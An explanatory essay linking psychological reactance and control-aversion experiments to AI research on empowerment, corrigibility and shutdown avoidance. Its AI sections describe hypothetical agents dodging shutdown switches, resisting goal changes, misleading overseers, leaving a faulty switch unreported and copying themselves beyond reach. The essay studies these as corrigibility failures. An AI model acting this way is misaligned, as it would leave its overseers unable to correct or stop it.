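# Psychological reactance, aversion to losing options, and resistance to shutdown

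## What does it mean to resist a restriction or a shutdown?

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that has been threatened or lost. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. Since 2005, a separate line of research has studied artificial agents that score each situation by how many different futures it leaves open. Such an agent gives a low score to being locked in a room and a lower one to being switched off. Both lines of research describe pushing back against restriction, but it is less clear whether they describe the same thing, or whether either describes resistance to control. The answer matters for building AI systems that accept correction.

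A tenant lives in a building with a roof terrace, which she visits perhaps once a year. One morning the landlord posts a notice closing it to residents, and by evening she has tried the door, complained to two neighbours and begun to think of the terrace as the best thing about the flat. The closure deprives her of only an hour of sunshine a year, but reactance theory defines a freedom as a specific behaviour that a person believes they can engage in now or later, so she had this freedom even when she wasn't using it. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory, that reactance occurs even though people do not always want the freedom in question.

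Suppose the designers of an office delivery robot give it an option bonus, a reward for being in states from which it can reach many distinguishable futures. One corridor runs past a wall switch that cuts the robot's power. With the power off, the robot has only one possible future, so it takes the other corridor. If its model of the world includes the technician's arm, it also rolls out of reach when the technician approaches. It does this even though its designers wrote no rule about the switch. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of one measure of this kind, treat a total loss of influence as equivalent to the agent's death and observe that maximising the measure produces a natural drive to avoid death. Some designers want this effect. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposes the measure as a way to quantify a robot's self-preservation.

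The tenant and the robot both resist losing something they had little use for, but apparently for different reasons. The robot steers around the switch for the same reason it would steer around a hole in the floor. The tenant might well have accepted the loss if a storm had wrecked the terrace, so the tenant's resistance seems to depend on someone having imposed the loss.

### States, actions and bits

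A state describes how things stand at one moment. For the robot, it can be as simple as which square of the floor it occupies. An action is something the agent can do in one time step. In the grid worlds that Salge and colleagues use as illustrations, the agent has five actions: move north, east, south or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

Counting actions therefore overstates how much choice the agent has, which depends on how many distinguishable states it can reach. In the middle of an open floor, the five actions lead to five different squares. In a corner, they lead to only three, because two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put.

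Researchers usually express that number in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one possibility out of eight takes three such questions, so eight reachable states equal three bits, and N reachable states equal log₂ N bits. The middle of the floor has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and the corner has log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A single reachable state equals zero bits, because there is nothing to choose. Halving the number of reachable states always removes exactly one bit, whether the number falls from a thousand to five hundred or from two to one.

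Salge and colleagues survey a measure called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions can carry into its own later observations. When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment equals the logarithm above. Only effects the agent can observe count, so a lamp that the robot can switch on but never see adds nothing to its score. The horizon is the number of future steps included in the calculation. With a horizon of two steps on an open floor, the robot has 25 possible action sequences, but they end on only 13 different squares, so its empowerment is about 3.7 bits.

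The idea of empowerment has a precursor in board games. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) starts from "mobility", the number of distinct moves open to a player, which is a powerful rule of thumb in games such as Othello. It treats money, a chimpanzee's social rank and the sugar around a bacterium as similar rough measures of how much their owner could do next. None of these measures depends on whether the options are good. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes explicit that empowerment measures possibility and not reward, so ten different bad outcomes score as high as ten different good ones.

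### Four kinds of restriction

*Removing one option* means deleting one action, or making one state unreachable, without changing the others. The tenant can still use her flat, the street and the park.

*Confinement* limits which states an agent can reach, but the agent's actions still work within those limits. A prisoner can still walk, read and argue, and a robot behind a locked door can still drive around the room. Confinement removes many options at once, but they return if it ends. Salge and colleagues list "imprisoned or free" with rich or poor and sick or healthy as choices on which nearly everyone agrees. They attribute this agreement to a general preference for keeping one's options open, other things equal.

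*Oversight* is an arrangement in which someone watches an agent and can block, correct or stop it. It may not remove any options at a given time, but it makes each one depend on another person not objecting. A learner driver whose instructor has a second brake pedal, for example, can make every turn that any other driver can, unless the instructor brakes. Oversight also differs from the other restrictions because someone has to carry it out. Rot can close a terrace, snow can confine a household and a flat battery can shut down a robot without anyone being involved.

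When overseers intervene, they may remove an option, confine the agent, shut it down or change its goals. Changing its goals can give the agent reason to resist even if it can still go everywhere and do everything it could before. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Corrigibility*. An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will judge a proposed new goal by its current one, and will usually see the change as a loss. This holds even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it the new goal from the start.

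*Shutdown* stops the agent from acting at all. Permanent shutdown is an absorbing state, one that the agent cannot leave once it has entered, and formal models often represent shutdown this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a room on the right, a room on the left and a shutdown state, and cannot come back from any of them. The right-hand room gives the agent more power over its future than the left-hand room, which gives it more than shutdown. An absorbing state does not describe a machine that an engineer powers down at night and restarts in the morning, so a model that treats every shutdown as absorbing assumes part of its conclusion.

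### Two senses of control

"Control" can mean an agent's own influence over the world, such as a learner driver's control of the car, or someone else's command over the agent, such as the instructor's control of the learner. Much of the confusion about resistance comes from switching between these meanings.

Writers on empowerment focus on an agent's influence. Salge and colleagues define empowerment as a measure of an agent's control over its environment together with its ability to sense that control. *Active Inference* (2026) divides influence into the control an agent could have in principle, given how the world works, and the control it believes it has. A robot that wrongly believes the door is locked could have more control than it believes it has.

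Psychologists use "control" in both senses, sometimes within the same theory. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, write that people need to have "personal control" as well as autonomy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe studies of the "controlling language" other people use on a person, meaning messages full of "must", "ought" and "should".

How much an agent can do and how much others control it vary independently. A castaway on a bare rock answers to nobody but can do almost nothing. A trainee surgeon works under close supervision, which allows her to perform operations that no hospital would let her attempt alone.

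The robot with the option bonus resists anything that shrinks its influence. Some commands do this, but so would a lightning strike on its power supply, and the robot would resist that in the same way if it could see it coming. The fact that the robot seeks control, and that switching it off is a way of controlling it, doesn't show that it resists control as such. That argument uses "control" to mean influence in the first premise and command in the second.

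Discussions of dangerous AI have a similar gap. Alexander Turner and his colleagues, who study why goal-seeking agents gather power, argued that agents tend to avoid shutdown because it forecloses options. That claim is about the agent's influence, and it takes a further argument to conclude that people would lose control of the agent or come under its power. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Turner and his colleagues fill this gap by suggesting, without much support, that avoiding shutdown leads to accumulating resources.

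*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to separate the meanings by defining power as optionality, which is being in a state from which more future goals remain attainable. An agent with any unachieved goal has reason to value optionality, even if it doesn't want power over anyone. The paper also distinguishes Turner's formal measure of power, the average value an agent could attain across a range of possible goals, from a bare count of reachable states. An agent could lose access to a dozen worthless states and keep its power in Turner's sense, while its empowerment fell.

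### What resistance can aim at

Suppose a manager announces that the office will lock at six every evening, and three employees object. Ruth has never stayed past five, but she liked knowing that she could. Tomasz has a bid due on Friday and needs the evenings to finish it. Dina leaves at half past five and has no plans to change, but she objects to the manager deciding when she goes home.

All three might sign the same petition, so the petition alone doesn't show what each of them is resisting. Their reactions to a change in the arrangement would show more. Either a laptop with remote access or a later deadline would satisfy Tomasz. Ruth wants the option itself back and would take a key, though she would probably never use it. Dina might accept a six o'clock closing without complaint if the staff had voted for it.

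Ruth resists the loss of the option itself. Tomasz resists because the restriction gets in the way of some other goal, which is called instrumental resistance. Dina's is resistance to control as such. She objects to someone else being in command, even when the restriction removes no option she values and hinders none of her goals.

Dina can also be said to have a goal, but the distinction between her and Tomasz still holds. Schumpe and Leander treat reactance in general as goal-directed, with autonomy and personal control at the top of a person's hierarchy of goals. On their account, Dina wants to run her own life and the locked door obstructs that. This describes her fairly, but nobody can state her goal without mentioning who decides, which isn't true of Tomasz's bid. If a burst pipe closed the building at six, Dina would no longer have a problem, while Tomasz's would be just as bad.

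Real cases are less clear-cut than the office example. Schumpe and Leander describe a man who pursues a woman his mother has warned him against. He may want the woman, want his mother to stop managing his life, or both, and quite possibly he couldn't say how much each motive matters.

The familiar argument about why machines might resist shutdown concerns goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee has that reason to stay on only until it delivers the coffee. The robot with the option bonus has no errand to finish. Its reward counts the futures it can reach, so it is more like Ruth than Tomasz.

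The same paper describes a stranger route to the same behaviour. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, but its training mistakenly attaches a small reward to steps that are only useful for reaching shutdown. The agent then has reason to keep taking such steps indefinitely without ever shutting down, because shutdown would end a reward that its designers never meant to offer. An observer might mistake this for defiance.

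### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by those responsible for the system. Soares and colleagues gave it four conditions, which in plain words run as follows:

1. The system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
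4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any new agent that it creates must be corrigible as well.

Only the first condition concerns resistance in the ordinary sense, and a system could meet it while failing the others. The office robot might stop whenever someone pressed the switch, but first persuade the technicians that they would never need to press it. It might pass a corroded switch cable every day without reporting it. Or it might start a copy of its software on a machine that has no switch.

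Thorstad (2026) asks for less in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, staying close to that opening condition. He wants an agent that shuts down on request in specified circumstances, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He refers to requests because a person may ask for shutdown without using a button. He also allows agents to encourage their own shutdown, since this could be welcome when a system's next action would be catastrophic. Soares and colleagues forbid this because an agent with a strong enough incentive to be off might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button. An agent that is eager to be shut down is therefore not necessarily corrigible, and its eagerness can make it less so.

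Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for bad behaviour will produce the property. They compare this approach to taking a toaster design that would burn the bread and adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think a system that never has an incentive to resist is safer than one that has the incentive but cannot act on it. To follow this advice, a designer has to know where the incentive comes from. In the office robot it comes from the option bonus, and in the coffee robot it comes from the errand. A system that objected to command in itself would still object without the bonus or the errand.

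## What happens when a person's freedom is threatened?

Brehm's theory divides the tenant's reaction to the closed terrace into four steps. She believes she is free to use the terrace, the landlord removes that freedom, the loss arouses reactance, and she tries to get the freedom back. Researchers have had the most trouble with the third step, reactance, because nobody can see it happen. Brehm restated the theory with Sharon Brehm in a 1981 book.

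According to *Don't Tread on Me*, a person has a freedom in Brehm's sense only if she knows about it and feels capable of using it. Locking the terrace should therefore arouse no reactance in a tenant who has never heard of it or can't manage the stairs. But a tenant who mistakenly thinks her lease covers the terrace should react as she would if it did.

At the second step, the theory distinguishes eliminating a freedom from threatening it. An outright ban eliminates the freedom, while a threat limits it but leaves the behaviour possible. An attempt at persuasion counts as a threat, and a favour can too if the recipient feels pressed to return it. Some threats don't involve a second person. In experiments from the 1970s, people showed signs of reactance after making a decision, presumably because choosing one thing rules out another. This suggests that reactance is not just resentment of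 other people's interference.

*Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* (Niesta Kayser, Graupmann and colleagues, 2016) describes reactance as an unpleasant state that can drive people to resist even when resisting doesn't bring them the best outcome.

### What makes reactance stronger

*We're all in this together*, a study of reactions to pandemic rules, links the size of reactance to how important the freedom seems to the person and how far the threat extends. Brehm also expected a stronger reaction when a freedom is the only way to meet some need. For example, taking away a hungry person's sandwich should arouse more reactance if they have no other food. Few researchers have tested this prediction.

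The proportion of freedoms affected should matter too, so losing one of two places to sit outdoors should be worse than losing one of twenty. Measuring options in bits gives a similar result, since going from two options to one loses a full bit, while going from twenty to nineteen loses only about 0.07 bits. But this measure leaves out how important each option is, which in Brehm's theory depends on what the person cares about.

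There is little evidence on whether reactance grows with the proportion of a person's freedoms that is threatened. *Don't Tread on Me* cites one experiment from 1970 that supports the idea, one from 1975 that does not, and little later work. *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency* nonetheless states that reactance increases considerably when a restriction covers a broader range of behaviour, which seems too confident.

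More severe threats to a person's freedom arouse more reactance, and people push back harder when a speaker is plainly trying to persuade them. Watching someone else lose a freedom can also arouse reactance, although people's bodily response comes later than when their own freedom is threatened.

A person's state of mind before their freedom is threatened affects how much reactance they feel. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain before they read it. Among people who felt uncertain, they found no difference in reactance between a controlling message and a supportive one.

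Brehm's remaining factor is the implied further threat. If the landlord closes the terrace, the tenant may start to wonder whether the bicycle shed will close too. The theory predicts that a restriction will arouse more reactance if it makes further restrictions seem likely.

More recent work suggests that one threat can either strengthen or weaken a person's reaction to the next. Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed a "reactive spiral", in which anger from one threat makes a person more sensitive to the next. Schumpe and colleagues describe a decoy effect, in which people vent their reactance on a first message and have less of it left for the second. Both could be right, since the spiral requires that the first reactance hasn't yet faded, and the decoy gives people a way to discharge it.

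### How people try to get a freedom back

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to use it. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect, because an attempt to prevent a behaviour produces more of it. *Don’t Tread on Me* gives the example of underage college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. A person may also do something similar to what was forbidden, such as smoking more after a ban on drugs.

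If a person can't exercise a threatened freedom herself, others can exercise it for her. For example, students who can't get a drink may watch their friends drink, or encourage them to.

The remaining forms change only what the person feels or says. She may want the forbidden thing more than she did. She may also become hostile to the person who restricted her, or disparage that person, which psychologists call derogating the source. None of this gives her back the freedom, so calling it restoration is a stretch. Doing so also makes the theory hard to disprove, because defiance, longing, insults and enjoying a friend's drink would all count as the predicted result. In a good experiment, researchers therefore have to specify in advance which of these they expect.

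When nothing restores the freedom, the person may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead, which resembles what psychologists call learned helplessness. Research from 1988 found that people were more motivated to restore a freedom when they thought doing so would be moderately difficult, and less motivated when they thought it impossible. Niesta Kayser and colleagues describe an earlier model by Wortman and Brehm that reconciles the two reactions. In this model, people who expect to have control try harder when they meet resistance, while people who expect little control do worse.

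### Notes from a stranger

Jack Brehm and John Sensenig ran an early test in 1966. Students made a series of choices between two alternatives, and a fictitious fellow participant sent them a note about the first, either stating a preference or telling them what to choose. According to Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance*, a page from an online psychology textbook, nearly 70 per cent of students who received a preference went along with it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who received an instruction. The experimenters also led some students to expect more notes, which should have implied further threats, but this made no significant difference.

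Sensenig and Brehm suspected that the hint of further threats had been too weak, and tried again with a stronger one in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (1968). They tested 99 women at Duke University and analysed the data from 90. Each woman first marked on a 31-point scale how far she agreed that federal aid to church-run schools should end. She then learned that she would write essays on five issues, and that another student would choose which side they would both take on the first issue. That student could ask her opinion before deciding.

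A note arrived soon afterwards. In the control group, it proposed a side and asked whether that was all right. In the other two groups, it announced a decision. Women in one of these groups expected to choose for themselves on the other four essays, while those in the other expected a note each time.

The experimenters made sure that every note assigned the side the woman already favoured. Before writing, the women marked their opinions again. On average, the control group had moved 1.37 points further towards the side they already favoured. The group that expected only one order had moved 0.27 points away from that side, a change that did not differ significantly from the control group's. The group that expected five orders had moved 4.17 points away, which differed significantly from both other groups.

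Dislike of the student who wrote the rude note does not seem to explain the result. Sensenig and Brehm asked the women to rate the other student's likability and competence, and the groups' averages differed by less than two points out of 31, which was not significant. Reactions varied a great deal within the group that expected five orders. Of these women, 63 per cent moved away from their earlier opinion, compared with 30 per cent of the control group, so a sizeable minority did not react as predicted.

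*The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms*, a master's thesis by Eyres (1974), used the same procedure in two experiments, and its principal analysis did not support Sensenig and Brehm's prediction about implied threats. With one success and two failures, the evidence for the effect is weak.

### Detergent, toys and candy

An order from a stranger about an essay is a mild restriction, and other early experiments had a similar weakness. Researchers reduced the number of records or paintings students could choose from and found significant reactance effects. But Mazis (1975) pointed out in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* that those students had not lost an important freedom and might have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

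Mazis found a more natural test in Miami. On 1 January 1972, the surrounding county banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates, to reduce water pollution. Some residents smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties or stockpiled it before the ban. Seven to nine weeks after the ban took effect, interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where these detergents were still legal. All had mainly used phosphate detergents during the previous six months.

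The women rated their phosphate detergent on seven qualities, using an 11-point scale. The Miami women's average was higher on all seven. The gap was about a point for stain removal (8.00 against 6.96) and for cleaning in cold water (8.52 against 7.47), but only a tenth of a point for gentleness. The Miami women were also less supportive of legal restrictions on phosphates and of a government role in protecting water.

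The Miami women may instead have rated the old detergent higher because the substitutes they were now using were worse by comparison. Mazis acknowledged this possibility and put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands without phosphates, so 23 of the women could keep buying their usual brand. Another 44 had to switch brands. Both groups were using a new product, but the switchers rated theirs lower on all seven qualities, giving it 6.14 for stain removal against the non-switchers' 7.41. Seventy-one per cent of switchers thought that washing without phosphates cost more, compared with 30 per cent of non-switchers.

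The women who had lost more choice thought less of the detergents that remained, but the two groups gave the banned detergent almost identical ratings. Mazis suggested that ratings of phosphate detergent were already too high to rise much, since they averaged 8.02 in Tampa. This explanation is a little strained, because he also reported that Miami's ratings were higher than Tampa's. Brand loyalty could also explain the switchers' complaints without reactance.

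*Counterfinality* treats the Miami result as an example of a wider pattern, in which people think a means to one goal is more effective because it works against another. On this account, phosphates seemed better at cleaning because of the legal trouble attached to them.

*Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975) credits Brehm and his colleagues with repeatedly showing that an object becomes more attractive when people can no longer have it. In a 1974 experiment, Allen and Allen asked preschoolers and fourth-graders to rank five toys, then told each child, without giving a reason, not to play with the one in third place. The children ranked the toys again about three minutes later. Fourth-graders now liked the forbidden toy more, as Brehm's finding would predict, but preschoolers liked it less. Psych Web compares the preschoolers' response to that of the fox who decided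 that the grapes were sour.

Being told not to do something may also feel more restrictive than being told to do it. In a pilot study reported in *Taming the white bear*, researchers gave candy to 181 students. They told some to eat it, told others not to, and gave the rest no instruction. On a nine-point scale of felt restriction, students told not to eat the candy averaged 6.81, compared with 5.80 for those given no instruction. The order to eat the candy had no such effect (4.28 compared with 4.39). But the researchers asked that group about their freedom to eat *other* food, which an order to eat candy hardly restricts.

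Niesta Kayser and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the restriction the same and changing only the words. Their participants counted letters on a screen using a search strategy they chose. For a second round, the experimenters told some that they must choose a different strategy and others that they must not choose the same one. Both instructions left the same strategies available, so the number of remaining options could not explain a difference between the groups. Participants who received the "must not" version reported more reactance, and greater reactance was associated with worse performance.

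### Measuring anger and objections

In most of the older experiments, researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects, such as a change of opinion or a higher rating for a forbidden object. Brehm thought nobody could measure it directly. Without a direct measure, researchers could reason in a circle, taking defiance as proof of reactance and then using reactance to explain the defiance.

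Later researchers tried to measure reactance itself, but disagreed about what it was. Some treated it as a kind of thinking and counted the objections that people listed after reading a message. Others treated it as an emotion, usually anger. In 2005, Dillard and Shen compared four models and found the most support for one they called intertwined, in which reactance combines anger and negative thoughts. Researchers usually measure the anger with four questions. They agree less about how to measure the thoughts, and some code written responses while others use a rating scale.

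A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains also supported the intertwined model. On that basis, *Don't Tread on Me* recommends that researchers treat the perception of a threat as a separate, earlier step. A person first sees a threat to her freedom, then becomes angry and starts to object, and then rejects the message.

This extra step matters because plenty of things besides a lost freedom make people angry. In one comparison of antidrug advertisements, the mild version told teenagers that their health, body and brain were their own, while the controlling version said that only complete idiots would do drugs. Teenagers who saw the mild version reported lower intentions to use cannabis than those who saw the controlling one. But the controlling version was also insulting, so we can't tell from anger alone whether the teenagers who saw it minded the control or the insult.

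Researchers at LMU Munich argue that the intertwined model also leaves unclear how the anger and the thoughts affect each other. In their preliminary alternative, a person first judges how far a restriction goes, whether someone is responsible for it, how relevant the freedom is to their goals, and whether they can do anything about the restriction. The second judgement would distinguish a restriction imposed by a landlord from one caused by a storm. The researchers have not yet published the full model.

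Reactance as described so far is a state, which comes and goes with the situation. Clinical psychologists have also treated it as a trait, a lasting tendency to see situations as threats to one's freedom. The best-known questionnaires for the trait ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". The trait can affect when the state arises. In one experiment, a message describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one describing it as voluntary, but only among people who scored high on the trait.

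Critics doubt that the trait scales measure reactance. People's scores don't consistently match their responses to messages that threaten their freedom, and some researchers suspect that the scales may only measure negative feelings, such as irritability.

### How large are the effects?

Since 2005, most experiments have compared two versions of a message, one in controlling language and one that suggests or invites. Two recent meta-analyses combine results from these experiments. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results generally agree with the theory but vary significantly from study to study, depending partly on the participants' age and gender and the type of sample.

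*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), published in the January 2026 issue of *Human Communication Research*, covers 33 studies. It reports each effect size as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Relationship | Correlation | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening language and anger | .21 | 28 |
| Threatening language and negative thoughts | .17 | 25 |
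| Threatening language and reactance overall | .20 | 53 |
| Anger and persuasion | −.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −.18 | 39 |

Reactance also did not differ detectably between messages that stressed what people would gain by complying and messages that stressed what they would lose by refusing. The estimated difference was close to zero.

A correlation of .20 is small but not negligible. Under standard statistical assumptions, if one person reads the forceful version and another reads the mild one, the first will show more reactance about 61 times out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so anger accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and negative thoughts for about 3 per cent.

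The first three figures in the table can show that wording causes reactance, because experimenters decide who reads the forceful version. The other figures are weaker evidence of causation because experimenters don't decide who gets angry. Someone who already rejects the advice may be both angrier and harder to persuade, with neither causing the other. Even if wording affected persuasion entirely through anger, the overall effect would be only about −.05 (.21 × −.23). A health agency should probably still choose the milder wording, because it costs nothing, but it shouldn't expect much from the change.

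Small changes of wording can also reduce resistance. *Don't Tread on Me* describes studies in which adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request made people more likely to comply, even though they had been free to refuse all along. Such reminders can fail or backfire when the message is already mild.

### From messages to bans

A drinker who reads "you must stop drinking" in a leaflet is still as free to drink as before. These meta-analyses therefore measure reactions to tone more than to losing an option. Tone may provoke people less than a locked door or a fine would, or it may provoke them more, because throwing away a leaflet is easier and safer than defying a ban.

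Studies of mandates have had mixed results. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, people considered either a voluntary version of a pro-environmental initiative or one of two mandatory versions. Average reactance was 2.13 for the voluntary version and 2.28 and 2.51 for the mandatory ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 110 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

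In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) studied 4,629 people in Germany and the United States across several surveys and two experiments. They found that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could lower people's intention to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. A mandate for one behaviour could thus make people less cooperative on others. These were stated intentions, though, and people don't always do what they say they will.

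Resistance to real rules also seems to fade once they take effect. Becker (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, reports on seven studies by Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm. They first examined surveys from around the introduction of workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands. They then ran experiments in Britain and Germany, telling half the participants that a measure was about to begin and the other half that it had been in place for a year. In both the surveys and the experiments, reactance was much stronger before a measure took effect than afterwards.

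Granulo and his colleagues propose that this happens because people think mainly about their own losses while a change is approaching, and more about the benefits to society once it has happened. When the researchers described those benefits in advance, participants were much less inclined to reject the measure. Participants are unlikely to have given up out of helplessness, because they hadn't spent a year fighting a law they couldn't overturn. They had only read that the year had passed.

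## Do people resist control itself or what it takes from them?

A smoking ban or a vaccine mandate removes an option, lets a government decide something that people used to decide for themselves, and implies that too few of them would have done the right thing unprompted. People may object to any of these. Sprengholz and colleagues measured reactance to compulsory vaccination as a whole, so their results can't show which part people minded.

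Economists have tried to separate the parts with games played for money, in which one person can impose a trivial restriction on another. They look for control aversion, which means treating someone less favourably for restricting one's choices. People might do this for different reasons. The tenant who lost her roof terrace might dislike the landlord deciding for her, whatever he decides. She might take the closure as a sign that he doesn't trust residents to behave there. Or she might think it unfair, because he had no right to close the terrace or no good reason. The landlord could settle the complaint about fairness by giving a good reason, and the one about distrust by proving that he trusted her. Neither would help if she simply disliked him deciding for her.

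### A minimum of five units

Falk and Kosfeld introduced the best-known of these games in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, who obtained the original software and repeated the experiment, describe it in detail in a working paper, *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010). It has two players, whom economists call the principal and the agent, but who are easier to think of as an employer and a worker. The game runs as follows:

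1. The worker starts with 120 units of experimental money, and the employer starts with nothing.
2. The employer decides whether to impose a minimum transfer. The experimenters fix its size at 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the group.
3. The worker chooses how much to hand over, and the experimenters double it. A transfer of 30 units costs the worker 30 and earns the employer 60.

The two players are anonymous and play only once. In the main version, each worker names two transfers in advance, one in case the employer imposes the minimum and one in case the employer doesn't, so the experimenters can compare what the same person would do in both situations.

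When the minimum was 5 units, workers gave an average of 12.2 units under it and 25.1 without it. With a minimum of 10, they gave 17.5 under it and 23.0 without it. With a minimum of 20, the difference was not significant, because the workers who had to give more made up for those who chose to give less. On standard economic reasoning, an employer should always impose the minimum, because it forces selfish workers to give something and shouldn't affect generous workers, who would have given more anyway. But most employers seem to have expected workers to react as they did. Only 26 per cent imposed the minimum of 5 and 29 per cent the minimum of 10, while about half imposed the minimum of 20.

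A minimum of 5 removes only five of the 121 possible transfers, a loss of about 0.06 bits. Nearly two-thirds of workers gave less under this minimum than without it. These workers would have given 32 units on average if left alone, so most of them probably had no use for the options they lost. Their reaction is therefore hard to explain by the value of those options.

Another version of the game provides further evidence against that explanation. The experimenters set a minimum transfer of 10 units, and the employer had no say in it. Workers could choose from the same range of transfers as when an employer imposed the minimum, but the negative effect disappeared. This suggests that workers had been responding to the employer's decision to impose the minimum.

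This result rules out the lost options as the main cause, but any of the tenant's three possible complaints could still explain it, because all three are absent when no employer chose the minimum. The worker is then not under an employer's command, has not been shown distrust and has nobody to accuse of unfairness. A fourth possibility is that workers give more to reward the small kindness of an employer who could have imposed a minimum and didn't. The gap between the two transfers would then partly measure gratitude for being left alone.

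### The same game in Jena and Trento

Ploner and his colleagues ran the game three more times with 364 students in Germany and Italy, using minimums of 5 and 10. They then ran a version with another 228 students in Jena, who received a flat fee of 10 euros whatever they chose. The table shows average transfers in units and the share of workers who gave less under the minimum than without it.

| Students | Minimum of 5: without it / under it | Gave less | Minimum of 10: without it / under it | Gave less |
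|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (Falk and Kosfeld) | 25.1 / 12.2 | 64% | 23.0 / 17.5 | 57% |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 16.7 / 13.8 | 40% | 13.8 / 14.7 | 28% |
| Trento, mainly economics and business | 11.2 / 12.1 | 29% | 9.5 / 12.5 | 23% |
| Jena, mainly economics and business | 20.5 / 15.5 | 41% | 16.0 / 13.8 | 45% |
| Jena, flat fee | 21.4 / 16.8 | 44% | 27.8 / 20.6 | 46% |

Some workers in every group gave less under the minimum, and those who did often cut their transfers sharply. But an employer also gains from the workers who would otherwise have given almost nothing. Of the 29 workers in the first Jena group with a minimum of 10, 17 gave about 9 units more on average under the minimum, mostly because they had to. Eight gave 16.5 units less on average, and four didn't change. The gains came to about 156 units and the losses, which economists call hidden costs of control, came to 132,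 so the minimum left employers slightly better off overall.

The first Jena group and the Zurich students gave similar amounts when the employer set a minimum, with no significant differences, but the Zurich students gave significantly more when the employer left them free. The Zurich students don't seem to have punished control any harder, which fits the idea that some of the original effect was a reward for trust.

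Ploner and his colleagues concluded that the original results came from characteristics of the students who took part, but they couldn't say which ones. Referees had suggested that students in Jena, in formerly communist East Germany, might be less bothered by control than students in Zurich. An international survey of values offered a rough test, because Italy scored more than twice as high as East Germany on valuing self-expression. If that value made people resent control, the students in Trento should have reacted more strongly than those in Jena, but a smaller share of them reacted at all. Neither group was representative of its country, though, so this is weak evidence about national differences.

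The working paper reported that its results "largely conflict with those of the original study". The same three researchers then added a fourth repetition, bringing the total to 476 students, and published the work as Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), *Hidden costs of control*, in which they wrote that they "largely confirm the existence of hidden costs of control". The extra students did not reverse the result. The working paper had already found hidden costs in its first repetition, and the published summary says that the costs were usually too small to undermine the employer's incentives significantly. Both versions report that some people react against control and that an employer often gains by imposing it anyway, but the working paper emphasises the conflict over whether control pays, while the published version emphasises the agreement that hidden costs exist. FORRT's *The Hidden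 Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed", which seems right.

The students also answered questions about five imaginary workplaces, in which the employer either trusted or controlled the staff. Like the original participants, they reported that they would be significantly less motivated under control. These answers and the flat-fee game, where the hidden costs of control did outweigh the benefits, suggest that people object to control more strongly when objecting costs them nothing. Evidence from imagined situations therefore probably overstates how far people will go to resist.

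### Distrust and a lack of understanding

Falk and Kosfeld's 2004 draft, *Distrust*, already described their experiment as showing that an employer's distrust damages a worker's motivation. In the 2006 version, most workers who reacted negatively said they saw the employer's decision as a signal of distrust, among other things.

If so, the workers were reading the signal correctly. In the first Jena repetition, the experimenters asked employers how much they expected to receive. Those who imposed the minimum of 5 expected about 8 units on average, compared with about 19 for those who didn't. Employers in the original study showed the same pattern. But they answered after making their decisions, so some may have adjusted their expectations to justify what they had done.

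In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Individual Differences in Control-Averse Behavior* (2018), Rudorf, Schmelz and colleagues asked why some people react to control much more than others. They scanned the brains of students at the University of Bern and analysed the results from 51 of them. Each student made 16 decisions about sharing money, each with a different stranger, by choosing between five levels of generosity. At level 1, the student kept 99 units and the stranger got 1, while at level 5 each got 80.

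In half the decisions, the stranger let the student choose freely. In the other half, the stranger asked for at least level 2, which removed only the most selfish option. The strangers were real people who had made their decisions in an earlier study, and the researchers paid out one randomly selected decision at the end.

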